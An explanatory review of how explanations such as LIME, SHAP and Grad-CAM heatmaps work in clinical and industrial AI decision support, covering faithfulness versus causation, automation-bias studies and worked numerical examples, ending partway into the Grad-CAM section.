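# Explanations in AI decision support for clinicians and industrial operators: what they can and cannot establish

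## What an explanation is, and what it may be claimed to show

AI decision support is software that recommends or ranks options for a person who makes the decision, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or an engineer deciding on a shutdown. An explanation is the reason the system displays with a recommendation. Ethics guidelines for medical AI often list explainability among their principles, on the ground that people cannot decide well on advice if they do not know its basis. Whether explanations improve decisions is disputed. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes two opposed camps and a scarcity of data that could settle the dispute.

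In one of Hildt's cases, from the emergency line in Copenhagen, software transcribed incoming calls, a classifier scored the text for signs of cardiac arrest, and the dispatcher received an alert to follow or ignore. An industrial counterpart is a maintenance system that uses vibration and temperature readings from a compressor to estimate how soon a bearing will fail, then advises the engineer on shift whether to stop the machine.

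The Copenhagen dispatchers received an alert with no explanation. Other systems add one. Feature scores rank the inputs, such as a patient's blood pressure or a bearing's vibration, by how much each contributed to the output; SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for computing them. Heatmaps do something similar for images by colouring the regions that score highest. A system may also retrieve past patients or breakdowns whose data resemble the current case. Language models write a rationale in ordinary sentences, and some cite sources, such as a clinical guideline or a page of a maintenance manual. A user can check a cited guideline without knowing anything about the model, but needs some knowledge of the model to check a feature score.

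### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can read directly how they reach their results. Short decision trees, lists of if-then rules and simple weighted scores are of this type. Hildt describes a tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults, one part of which uses if-then rules. The rules give a "yes" when the patient's score on a standard diagnostic interview is above a threshold and a "no" when it is below. If the patient shows several signs of overlapping conditions, such as bipolar disorder or substance abuse, a higher-priority rule instead refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist.

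Nobody can read a deep neural network in this way, so developers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or model produces after the output. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near a single case, but the simple model may be a poor approximation. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that small changes to the input can change a post-hoc explanation and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

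A study of Alzheimer's disease described in Hildt's article shows how hard such output can be to interpret. Researchers trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans, and each was more than 82% accurate. They then applied LIME to all three, and the brain regions it marked only partly overlapped. Hildt finds this counterintuitive, since a doctor would expect the same or very similar regions to matter each time. The disagreement is evidence against reading any one of the maps as a map of the disease. The maps could still be right about the networks, because three networks may well reach similar accuracy using different brain regions.

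A readable model avoids the problem of approximation, but other problems remain. The rules in the attention-deficit tool came from national guidance and interviews with one clinician. A doctor can see exactly what the rules do, but they may still be wrong for a particular patient.

### Four claims that one explanation may be used to support

People put the same chart or paragraph to different uses, and much confusion about explainability comes from running these together. An explanation may serve as support for any of four claims:

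- Faithfulness: the factors that the explanation names are the ones that produced the output.
- Correctness: the recommendation is right in this case.
- Causation: the named factors bring about the outcome in the world, so that acting on them would help.
- Benefit: users decide better with the explanation than without it.

Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence. Experiments on the model can test faithfulness, while correctness depends on the patient's eventual diagnosis or on what the mechanic finds inside the machine. Showing causation requires knowledge of the disease or the wear process, ideally from interventions. To establish benefit, researchers must compare people who see the explanation with people who do not.

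Faithfulness is the most technical of the four, and researchers disagree on how to measure it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Suppose a compressor alarm comes with the explanation "vibration, not temperature". Reading it should make an engineer better at predicting that a lower vibration reading would cancel the alarm and a lower temperature reading would not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies can give different results. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless the test is named.

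Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and it does not measure faithfulness. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) notes that an explanation can be meaningful to its user without being faithful to the model, factually true or valid in the field concerned. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model may give a wrong answer with a faithful account of how it got there, or a convincing account that leaves out what really influenced the answer. The convincing but incomplete account is more dangerous for a user who has no other check.

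Four invented cases show that none of the four claims implies another.

A model classifies a healthy patient's chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, and the heatmap explaining the result highlights the letter that technicians place on the film to show left or right. The heatmap is faithful because the model does rely on the letter, but the letter does not cause disease. The doctor mistakes the highlighted patch for an infection at the top of the lung and prescribes an antibiotic she would otherwise have withheld.

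Suppose a maintenance system correctly recommends replacing a bearing. Vibration readings triggered the alarm, but the on-screen explanation attributes it to humidity. The engineer knows that humidity does not harm a sealed bearing, concludes that the alarm is false, and lets the machine run until it breaks.

A lung-screening system recommends a biopsy for a smoker and cites his smoking. Smoking does cause lung cancer, and giving it up would help him. But the system's high risk score came from a scanner artefact, and the shadow on the image is harmless. The doctor, who had doubts about the biopsy, orders it after reading the rationale.

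An explanation can lead to a better decision even when everything in it is wrong. Suppose an alarm recommends replacing a pump's motor and gives the motor current as the reason. The model barely used the current, the current has nothing to do with the fault, and the motor is sound. Without the explanation, the engineer would have ordered a new motor. Because she can see that the current is normal, she inspects the pump first and finds a blocked inlet. Showing that explanations improve decisions in general would require comparing many decisions made with and without them.

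In real trials, too, an AI system can give correct answers without helping the people who use it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. The model alone reached a median score of 92%. The physicians with access to it scored 76%, and those who used conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did not establish why physicians with access to the model scored so far below the model alone.

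### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that nothing in a model or its explanation can justify the step from faithfulness to causation, even when both are perfect. This step is easy to take without noticing. Let *f* be the real relation between inputs and outcomes, *h* the model that approximates it, and *g* the explanation that a post-hoc method derives from *h*. Reliability means that the outputs of *h* match the outcomes that *f* produces, and faithfulness means that *g* accurately describes *h*. Neither property depends on whether *h* works the same way as *f*, but a causal claim is about how *f* works.

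Oh and Jin develop the argument through three cases. In a 2021 study, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but heatmaps showed that they relied partly on side markers and the edges of the image. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's images, which changed the networks' outputs much more than swapping equally large patches chosen at random. Positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The heatmaps had been faithful throughout, but they showed the side markers in the same colours as real lung changes. Telling the two apart required knowledge of where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

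Testing at new hospitals exposed that shortcut, but it cannot expose every shortcut. Suppose that sick patients everywhere lie on the table a little differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on disease will then make the same predictions for every patient researchers can collect, so validation on those patients cannot distinguish the models. A sick patient who lies the way healthy patients do would distinguish them. Researchers would have to produce that case deliberately, for instance by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone alike, and to do so they must already know something about the disease or the procedure.

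The third case is a model that uses no shortcut and whose outputs match reality on every input. Two such models can compute the same outputs by different internal steps, with only one model's steps resembling the process in nature. Both models are perfectly reliable, and both may have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who has one of them therefore cannot tell from its reliability and the faithfulness of its explanation whether its steps resemble the natural process.

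Oh and Jin accept that building causal knowledge into a model from the start can allow a faithful explanation of the model to describe the world as well. But they argue that this knowledge comes from the model's designer and is only as detailed as the designer made it. They also accept that explanations of ordinary models can suggest hypotheses, which independent theory or experiment may confirm.

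Oh and Jin write about scientific discovery, but their argument also applies when a clinician or engineer moves from forecasting an outcome to trying to change it. A model may accurately predict death in intensive care from the fact that a patient is receiving a strong drug to raise blood pressure, and an explanation may faithfully report this. Doctors give the drug to the sickest patients, and withdrawing it would not save them. Similarly, hot oil may predict compressor failure because a worn bearing heats the oil, but cooling the oil will not mend the bearing. Oh and Jin agree that a good record of prediction is reason enough to believe the forecast itself. An experienced doctor may also draw a sound causal conclusion from a faithful list of factors, but she also uses medical knowledge that the list does not contain.

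### Automation bias

The benefit of automated advice depends on how people respond to it. Automation bias is the well-documented tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. It usually leads to overreliance, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting the advice when it is right. The Copenhagen trial may be an example of underreliance. The classifier recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers and did so faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers who did not. No study has investigated why, though Hildt considers the lack of an explanation and the high number of false alarms possible reasons.

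The psychologist Linda Skitka studied automation bias for NASA in the 1990s. In *Automation*, she distinguishes two kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or even though that information contradicts it. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

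*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a much-cited 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification for breast images. Each image came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers reason to trust the system; of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience gave some protection, although only five readers were in the very experienced group.

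The study behind these numbers is several years old and used no AI. The researchers prepared the suggestions themselves. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% does not measure the harm AI does relative to working alone. The study also did not test explanations. The interface could display a heatmap, as the illustrations in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show, but the researchers did not compare reading with and without it.

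*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that includes the missing comparison with unaided reading. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

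Errors of omission have attracted less attention. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert as reassurance. They argue that the resulting harm seldom appears in incident reports, because the record shows only that a doctor overlooked something. If a system displays explanations only with its alerts, they cannot help prevent this error, because a missed case produces no alert.

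### A hundred cases

None of this means that AI support does harm on balance. In the Swedish screening trial of 105,934 participants that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A system that is usually right can improve average results while its users get worse at catching its errors, and an explanation can have both effects too.

In an invented example, the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, users follow 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 95% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. In this example, users who reject wrong advice then find the right answer half the time, and users who reject right advice end up wrong.

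| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Right answers after rejecting wrong advice | 5 | 2 |
| Correct decisions in all | 73 | 78 |

With explanations, accuracy rises from 73 to 78, but users reject only 4 of the AI's 20 errors, down from 10. The explanations have made all advice more convincing, especially wrong advice. If a trial reported only accuracy, the explanations would look like a success.

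If the AI is right in only 50 of the 100 cases and users behave as before, accuracy falls from 55 to 52.5. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Explanations add 0.10 × *p* correct decisions per case, because users follow more right advice, and remove 0.15 × (1 − *p*), because users reject fewer errors and would have answered half of those cases correctly. The two effects balance at *p* = 0.6, so the same explanations given to the same users raise accuracy above that point and lower it below. In a hospital whose patients differ from those in the trial, or a plant with older machines, *p* may be on the other side of 0.6.

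The result changes again if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose following wrong advice does twice the harm of any other mistake. With the AI right in 80 cases, total harm then rises from 37 to 38 when users see explanations, even though accuracy improves by five points.

The same pattern appears in real data from Skitka's experiment, although it tested an automated aid rather than explanations. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated flight task with 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. But of the six events the aid failed to announce, they missed an average of 2.44, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six false directives, although the experimenters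 had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not always accurate.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) analysed right and wrong advice separately. In the study, 120 medical students prescribed for simulated patients, each of whom had one dangerous drug on the list. Without alerts, the students overlooked the danger in 49.1% of scenarios. With correct alerts, they overlooked it in 8.3%. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one, they overlooked it in 77.8%. Pooling the scenarios with correct and incorrect alerts gives about 44%, which would look like a modest improvement on 49.1%. Trials of explanations must therefore report separately how often users followed right advice and wrong advice, with and without the explanation.

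## Feature scores: a maintenance alarm and a clinical risk score

LIME and SHAP, two feature attribution methods, compute their scores by varying a model's inputs and recording how its output changes. In their general form, they need no access to the model's inner workings, so a developer can apply the same software to a compressor alarm and to a score for a patient's risk of death. A draft European rule on AI in drug manufacturing mentions both methods.

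### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The software makes many altered copies of a case, for instance 5,000, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In one illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

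Formally, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the original model and L measures how much *g* differs from *f* on the altered copies. The weighting π makes close copies count more than distant ones, and Ω penalises a *g* that is too complicated to read.

LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who read the list could see that the classifier relied on irrelevant words, which was not apparent from its accuracy.

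However, the choice of neighbourhood can determine the scores. Suppose an alarm rings whenever vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second, and a machine is vibrating at 9. If LIME's copies range from 8 to 10, the alarm rings for all of them, so vibration makes no difference in the simple model and scores zero, even though it alone set off the alarm. If the copies range from 5 to 13, vibration gets a high score.

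Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple sum that is faithful where the model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing the user the result. That check would miss the zero in the alarm example, because a flat line fits the copies between 8 and 10 perfectly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the scores are also uncertain because LIME samples its copies at random.

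### SHAP and the bearing alarm

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the participants and the change in the model's output as the proceeds. A feature's score is the amount it adds to the expected output, averaged over all orders in which the features could be added:

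φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature *i*. M is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The bracketed term is the change in expected output when feature *i* is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

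Suppose a bearing-failure model uses vibration, V, and temperature, T. For one machine, the expected output is 0.10 with neither reading, 0.50 with V alone, 0.20 with T alone and 0.80 with both. The features can be added in only two orders, V first or T first.

| Order | V adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|
| V, then T | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| T, then V | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

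Each feature adds more when it comes second, because the two readings together raise the output by 0.20 more than their separate effects combined. Averaging splits this extra 0.20 equally between them. With ten features there are more than 3.6 million orders, so the software usually estimates the average.

The scores of 0.50 and 0.20 sum to 0.70, the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three requirements. The scores must sum to the output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three.

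This result describes how the scores divide up an output, and it holds whether the output is right or wrong. If a loose sensor mount causes the high vibration reading and the bearing is in good condition, the engineer sees the same bars, 0.50 and 0.20, with the same total, so the fact that the scores add up is no evidence that the alarm is right.

### Credit for a sensor the model never reads

To compute v(S), the software needs the model's output for a machine with some readings missing. Most models cannot run with missing readings, so the software has to fill them in, which it can do in more than one way.

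A different model reads only V, at a plant where T moves exactly with V. Its output is 0.10 on average and 0.80 for the machine in question. If the software fills in a missing reading by drawing it at random from the plant's records, independently of the other reading, adding T alone leaves the expected output at 0.10. Adding V raises it to 0.80, whether V is added before or after T, so V scores 0.70 and T scores 0.

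Now suppose the software infers a missing reading from the one it has. T moves exactly with V, so the software can work out V from T alone, and the expected output is 0.80 with either reading alone. Whichever reading comes first adds the whole 0.70 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.35.

Both calculations give valid Shapley values that sum to 0.70. Independent filling shows which inputs the output depends on, while inference shows which readings help to predict the output. An engineer who sees 0.35 beside temperature may send someone to check a sensor that could not have affected the alarm. This can happen even when the correlation is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a similar case with two yes-or-no features, in which the feature the model does not read gets a non-zero score whenever the two are correlated.

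Researchers have argued over which calculation is correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend independent filling in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They note that SHAP's software already used it as an approximation, although the theory behind SHAP required inference, and that other researchers then "improved" SHAP in the wrong direction. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, arguing that independent filling tests the model on cases that never occur. At the plant, it would create data for machines that shake violently while staying cool. This does no harm when the model uses only V, but a model that uses both V and temperature may give erratic outputs for such machines, and those outputs would affect the scores.

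*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference in a clinical risk score. The researchers used records of 25,535 people from a US health survey to train a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index. Body mass index scored zero with independent filling, but with inference it received some of the credit because it is correlated with the other features, whose scores shrank.

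Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between independent filling and inference should depend on the purpose, and they tested two cases. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants changed their features to average values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with scores from independent filling, because inference can give high scores to features the model does not use, and changing those does not affect the prediction. The second test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Scores from inference recovered more of the 40. A model may use only one of several correlated genes, but inference can also give credit to the others, which helps a biologist who wants to find the whole group. Inference can also reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive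 feature, such as ethnicity, that its developers left out.

A doctor or engineer who asks why an alarm rang usually wants to know about the model, so independent filling is the better default. But a chart labeled "SHAP" could come from either calculation, and a user who doesn't know which one was used can't tell whether a bar means that the model used the sensor's reading.

### Why neither calculation supports cooling the bearing

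Chen and colleagues call independent filling "interventional", a term that is easy to misread because the calculation changes only a number that enters the model, not the temperature of the bearing itself. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally relevant if setting it to a different value changes the distribution of the outcome. In the maintenance case, the outcome is whether the bearing fails, but a SHAP calculation can run on the model's outputs alone, without any data on failures.

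As in the earlier compressor example, cooling does not undo wear. With the original model, which reads both sensors, cooling may even lower the output enough to stop the alarm while the bearing keeps wearing out. A score of zero also does not rule out temperature as a cause. Heat could be ruining the lubricant and hastening the failure, and T would still score zero in the independent calculation because the model used there does not read it.

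The same caution applies to the mortality model, in which higher blood pressure and a larger waist lowered the predicted risk of death. One possible reason is that serious illness can lower both blood pressure and weight.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) proposes building causal knowledge into the scores. Its calculation uses the outcome expected when someone intervenes to set the other features. Except in special cases, that is harder to estimate than the averages a model can learn from records. To use this method, an engineer would first need a causal account of how bearings fail.

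### When the scores conflict or mislead

Two attribution methods can give different scores for the same output even when both are applied correctly. A simpler alternative to SHAP, often called occlusion, removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. For the original alarm, removing V takes the output from 0.80 to 0.20 and removing T takes it to 0.50, so V scores 0.60 and T scores 0.30. The ranking is the same as with SHAP, but the scores sum to 0.90. For the model that reads only V, occlusion with inference gives both sensors zero, because each reading can be inferred from the other. An engineer could therefore see V and T scored at 0.70 and 0, 0.35 and 0.35, or 0 and 0 for the same machine and model.

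SHAP can also assign zero to the feature that decides the output. Suppose a model rates the urgency of a repair from 0 to 100. It gives 60 to every machine that vibrates strongly, whether hot or cool. It gives machines that vibrate little 80 if they are hot and 0 if they are cool. The four combinations of vibration and temperature are equally common, so the average rating is 50.

A machine that is hot and vibrates strongly has a rating of 60, and would still have that rating if it were cool. V raises the expected rating from 50 to 60 when it comes first and lowers it from 70 to 60 when it comes after T, so the two effects cancel and V scores 0. T adds 20 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it scores 10. The chart would show temperature as the only reason for the rating, although vibration alone determines it. Occlusion would give V a score of −10 and T a score of 0. Vibration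 and temperature are uncorrelated here, so the method of filling in missing readings makes no difference.

Researchers have built more elaborate models with the same defect. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes a decision tree in which SHAP assigns zero to the only features that influence a prediction and nonzero scores to features that have no influence on it. Adjusting the tree's outputs for cases unlike the one being explained produces these scores, because it changes the averages that SHAP uses without changing the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that there are arbitrarily many such models and constructs one whose inputs and outputs vary continuously.

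Most users will read SHAP scores as a list of what the output depends on, and the scores in these examples are misleading when read that way. A defender of SHAP can reply that the mistake is in the reading, because the scores correctly describe how the expected output changes as features become available, but this does not help much in a clinic. The examples are also constructed, so they prove that misleading scores can occur but do not show how often they occur in models that hospitals and plants use.

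A positive score can also mislead a plant that wants to know which sensors it could do without. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which one quantity influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third influences the outcome directly. Once the third is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. Such features can still have positive Shapley values, because the calculation includes orders in which they are added early, when they are still informative.

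A feature's score also depends on how the data encode it, according to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025). An auditor may therefore be wrong to take a low score for age or race as a sign that a model treats people alike.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read directly. Her main argument is that an explanation simpler than the model cannot be completely faithful to it. The explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases, and the user cannot tell whether the present case is one of them. An explanation that matched the model in every respect would be an equivalent model that people can read, so nobody would need the original.

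Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly 50 researchers. They define any post-hoc explanation of an opaque model as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes than use explanations to win users' trust, though they accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

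The argument proves only that a post-hoc explanation leaves something out, not that what remains is false. When the independent calculation gives T a score of zero for a model that reads only V, the zero is true and useful, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Users still need a way to tell a true zero from the false one in the repair example, and the chart does not provide it.

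Lundberg and Lee agree with Rudin that a simple model is its own best explanation. They disagree with her about accuracy, because on large datasets the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. If an opaque model misses fewer failing bearings, replacing it with a simple one means that more failing bearings go undetected. Rudin answers that simple models often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful measurements.

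*Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* reports that interpretability need not reduce accuracy in detecting a thickened heart muscle from electrocardiograms, and cites Rudin in support. But it explains its predictions with SHAP, the kind of post-hoc method Rudin wants to avoid. It is therefore better evidence that named measurements can be enough for good predictions than that readable models are as accurate as opaque ones.

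The type of data matters more than either side's general claims. A rule about vibration and temperature is easy to write down and check. A single pixel of an X-ray or instant of a raw vibration signal means nothing by itself, so a rule over thousands of them would be unreadable. Somebody must first turn the image or signal into named measurements, as commercial software had done for the electrocardiograms, and this may lose useful information. Rudin's case is strong for a bearing alarm with a handful of sensors or a risk score based on blood tests, and weaker for raw images.

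### How doctors respond to the scores

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested how much explanations change doctors' decisions. The 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice, with six written cases in each of three conditions, presented in varying order: the advice alone, the advice with a SHAP chart, and the advice with both a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation.

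The researchers measured weight of advice, which is how far a doctor moves from their first answer toward the system's advice, as a share of the gap between the two. If a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends six and the doctor settles on four, the weight is 0.5. On average, the doctors moved about half of the distance with the result alone, about 61% with SHAP and nearly three quarters with the clinical interpretation added. Average scores on a trust questionnaire rose in the same order, from 25.7 to 28.9 to 31.0. Weight of advice rose most among senior staff, from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.73 with the full explanation.

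Doctors always saw the clinical interpretation together with the SHAP chart, so the comparison does not show the interpretation's effect on its own. More importantly, the study's abstract reports acceptance without separating right advice from wrong, and does not mention a test with wrong advice. The figures show that explanations persuade doctors, but not whether the doctors made better decisions.

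Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, a study of decisions about admission to intensive care, physicians moved 34% of the way towards the advice, although their median trust in the models was 4 out of 10. Format can also affect what people report. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found that members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted occlusion scores more than SHAP scores. When the researchers controlled for format, the only remaining difference was between occlusion shown as text and SHAP shown as a chart, which suggests that participants mainly preferred text.

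*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that adding a feature-importance explanation to an AI's suggestion did not significantly increase adherence to the suggestion. The suggestion alone may already have persuaded most of the participants who could be persuaded, and several participants found the listed variables physiologically implausible. The article also describes a study of a psychiatric medication tool in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations.

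Clinicians tend to judge feature scores by whether they look familiar. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a set of interviews with cardiovascular staff, one clinician approved of a SHAP chart because it ranked first the blood marker they would have guessed. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value is. Checking an explanation against expectations tests its plausibility, and a model that had learned a shortcut could pass if its explanation happened to list the usual markers.

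*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports how intensive-care staff interpret conflicting explanations. The researchers interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. For each patient, the screen listed the three main factors from each of two explanation methods. In one scenario, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the other method's factors did. In the other scenario, both methods included the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

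Most participants were not troubled by the conflict, provided the alert was accurate. They regarded it as a prompt to examine the patient, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior doctor was less comfortable and said a factor out of context could make them less certain.

This attitude is sensible when an alert is known to be correct, and Rahman and colleagues chose only cases with correct alerts. On a real ward, staff don't know in advance whether an alert is correct. A conflict between explanations might then give them good reason to doubt it, or it might lead them to dismiss a correct alert. Participants gave their opinions of a desktop prototype in interviews, so the study cannot show which is more common.

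*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) did include wrong predictions. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real COVID-19 cases, along with predictions of whether the patients needed hospital care. Each case came with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree fitted around the case, and a Bayesian network, a readable model that shows how probabilities depend on each other. The first five predictions each clinician saw were correct, and the last five were incorrect.

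The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, but not which ones. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions, with individual rates from 70% to 100%. Even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they must have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 incorrect ones (72%).

SHAP was the most popular explanation, but the two clinicians who thought aloud during the task spent only about 17 seconds on each chart. The Bayesian network, the only model in the study that needed no post-hoc explanation, received the lowest ratings for understandability and for help with the decision. This complicates Rudin's proposal, because a doctor on a shift may not be able to read a model that experts can. Poor training before the survey could also explain the low ratings. Bergomi and colleagues report that the SHAP explanations agreed with the model's output in all 50 cases, but SHAP scores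 sum to the output by design, so agreement was almost guaranteed.

Warnings about automation bias often start from the 86% figure, which does suggest overreliance. But the study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what had happened to the patient during the pandemic, and sending a borderline patient home may not have been the only reasonable choice. The two clinicians who thought aloud found the cases with incorrect predictions much harder to classify than those with correct ones. The study did not record clinicians' own decisions before they saw the predictions, and it had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations increased agreement with wrong advice.

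## Heatmaps: the Michigan trial with a biased chest X-ray model

Most research on heatmaps concerns radiology and other medical imaging, but factory inspection systems also use them, and one arm of a dermatology trial received them. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of how clinicians respond to explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 of the studies.

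### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed the method for convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer looks for certain patterns and records where it finds them in a set of grids called feature maps. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to larger structures. The grids in the last convolutional layer are coarse, often 14 by 14 cells, but they still follow the layout of the image. Grad-CAM works on that layer in four steps:

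1. Choose an output, such as the score for pneumonia, and calculate how much it would change if the value in each cell of each feature map rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients.
2. Average the gradients over all the cells of a feature map. The average is that feature map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

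In symbols, with *y* for the score, *A*ₖ for feature map *k* and *Z* for the number of cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to haze and has a weight of 0.5 for pneumonia. The other responds to clear lung and has a weight of −0.4.

| Cell | Haze | Clear lung | Weighted total | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
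| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Upper right | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The upper right is the hottest area. The upper left contains evidence against pneumonia, but on the heatmap it looks the same as the lower left, where the network detected no evidence either way. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals to show only what supports the chosen output. A doctor weighing a diagnosis would also want to see the evidence against it.

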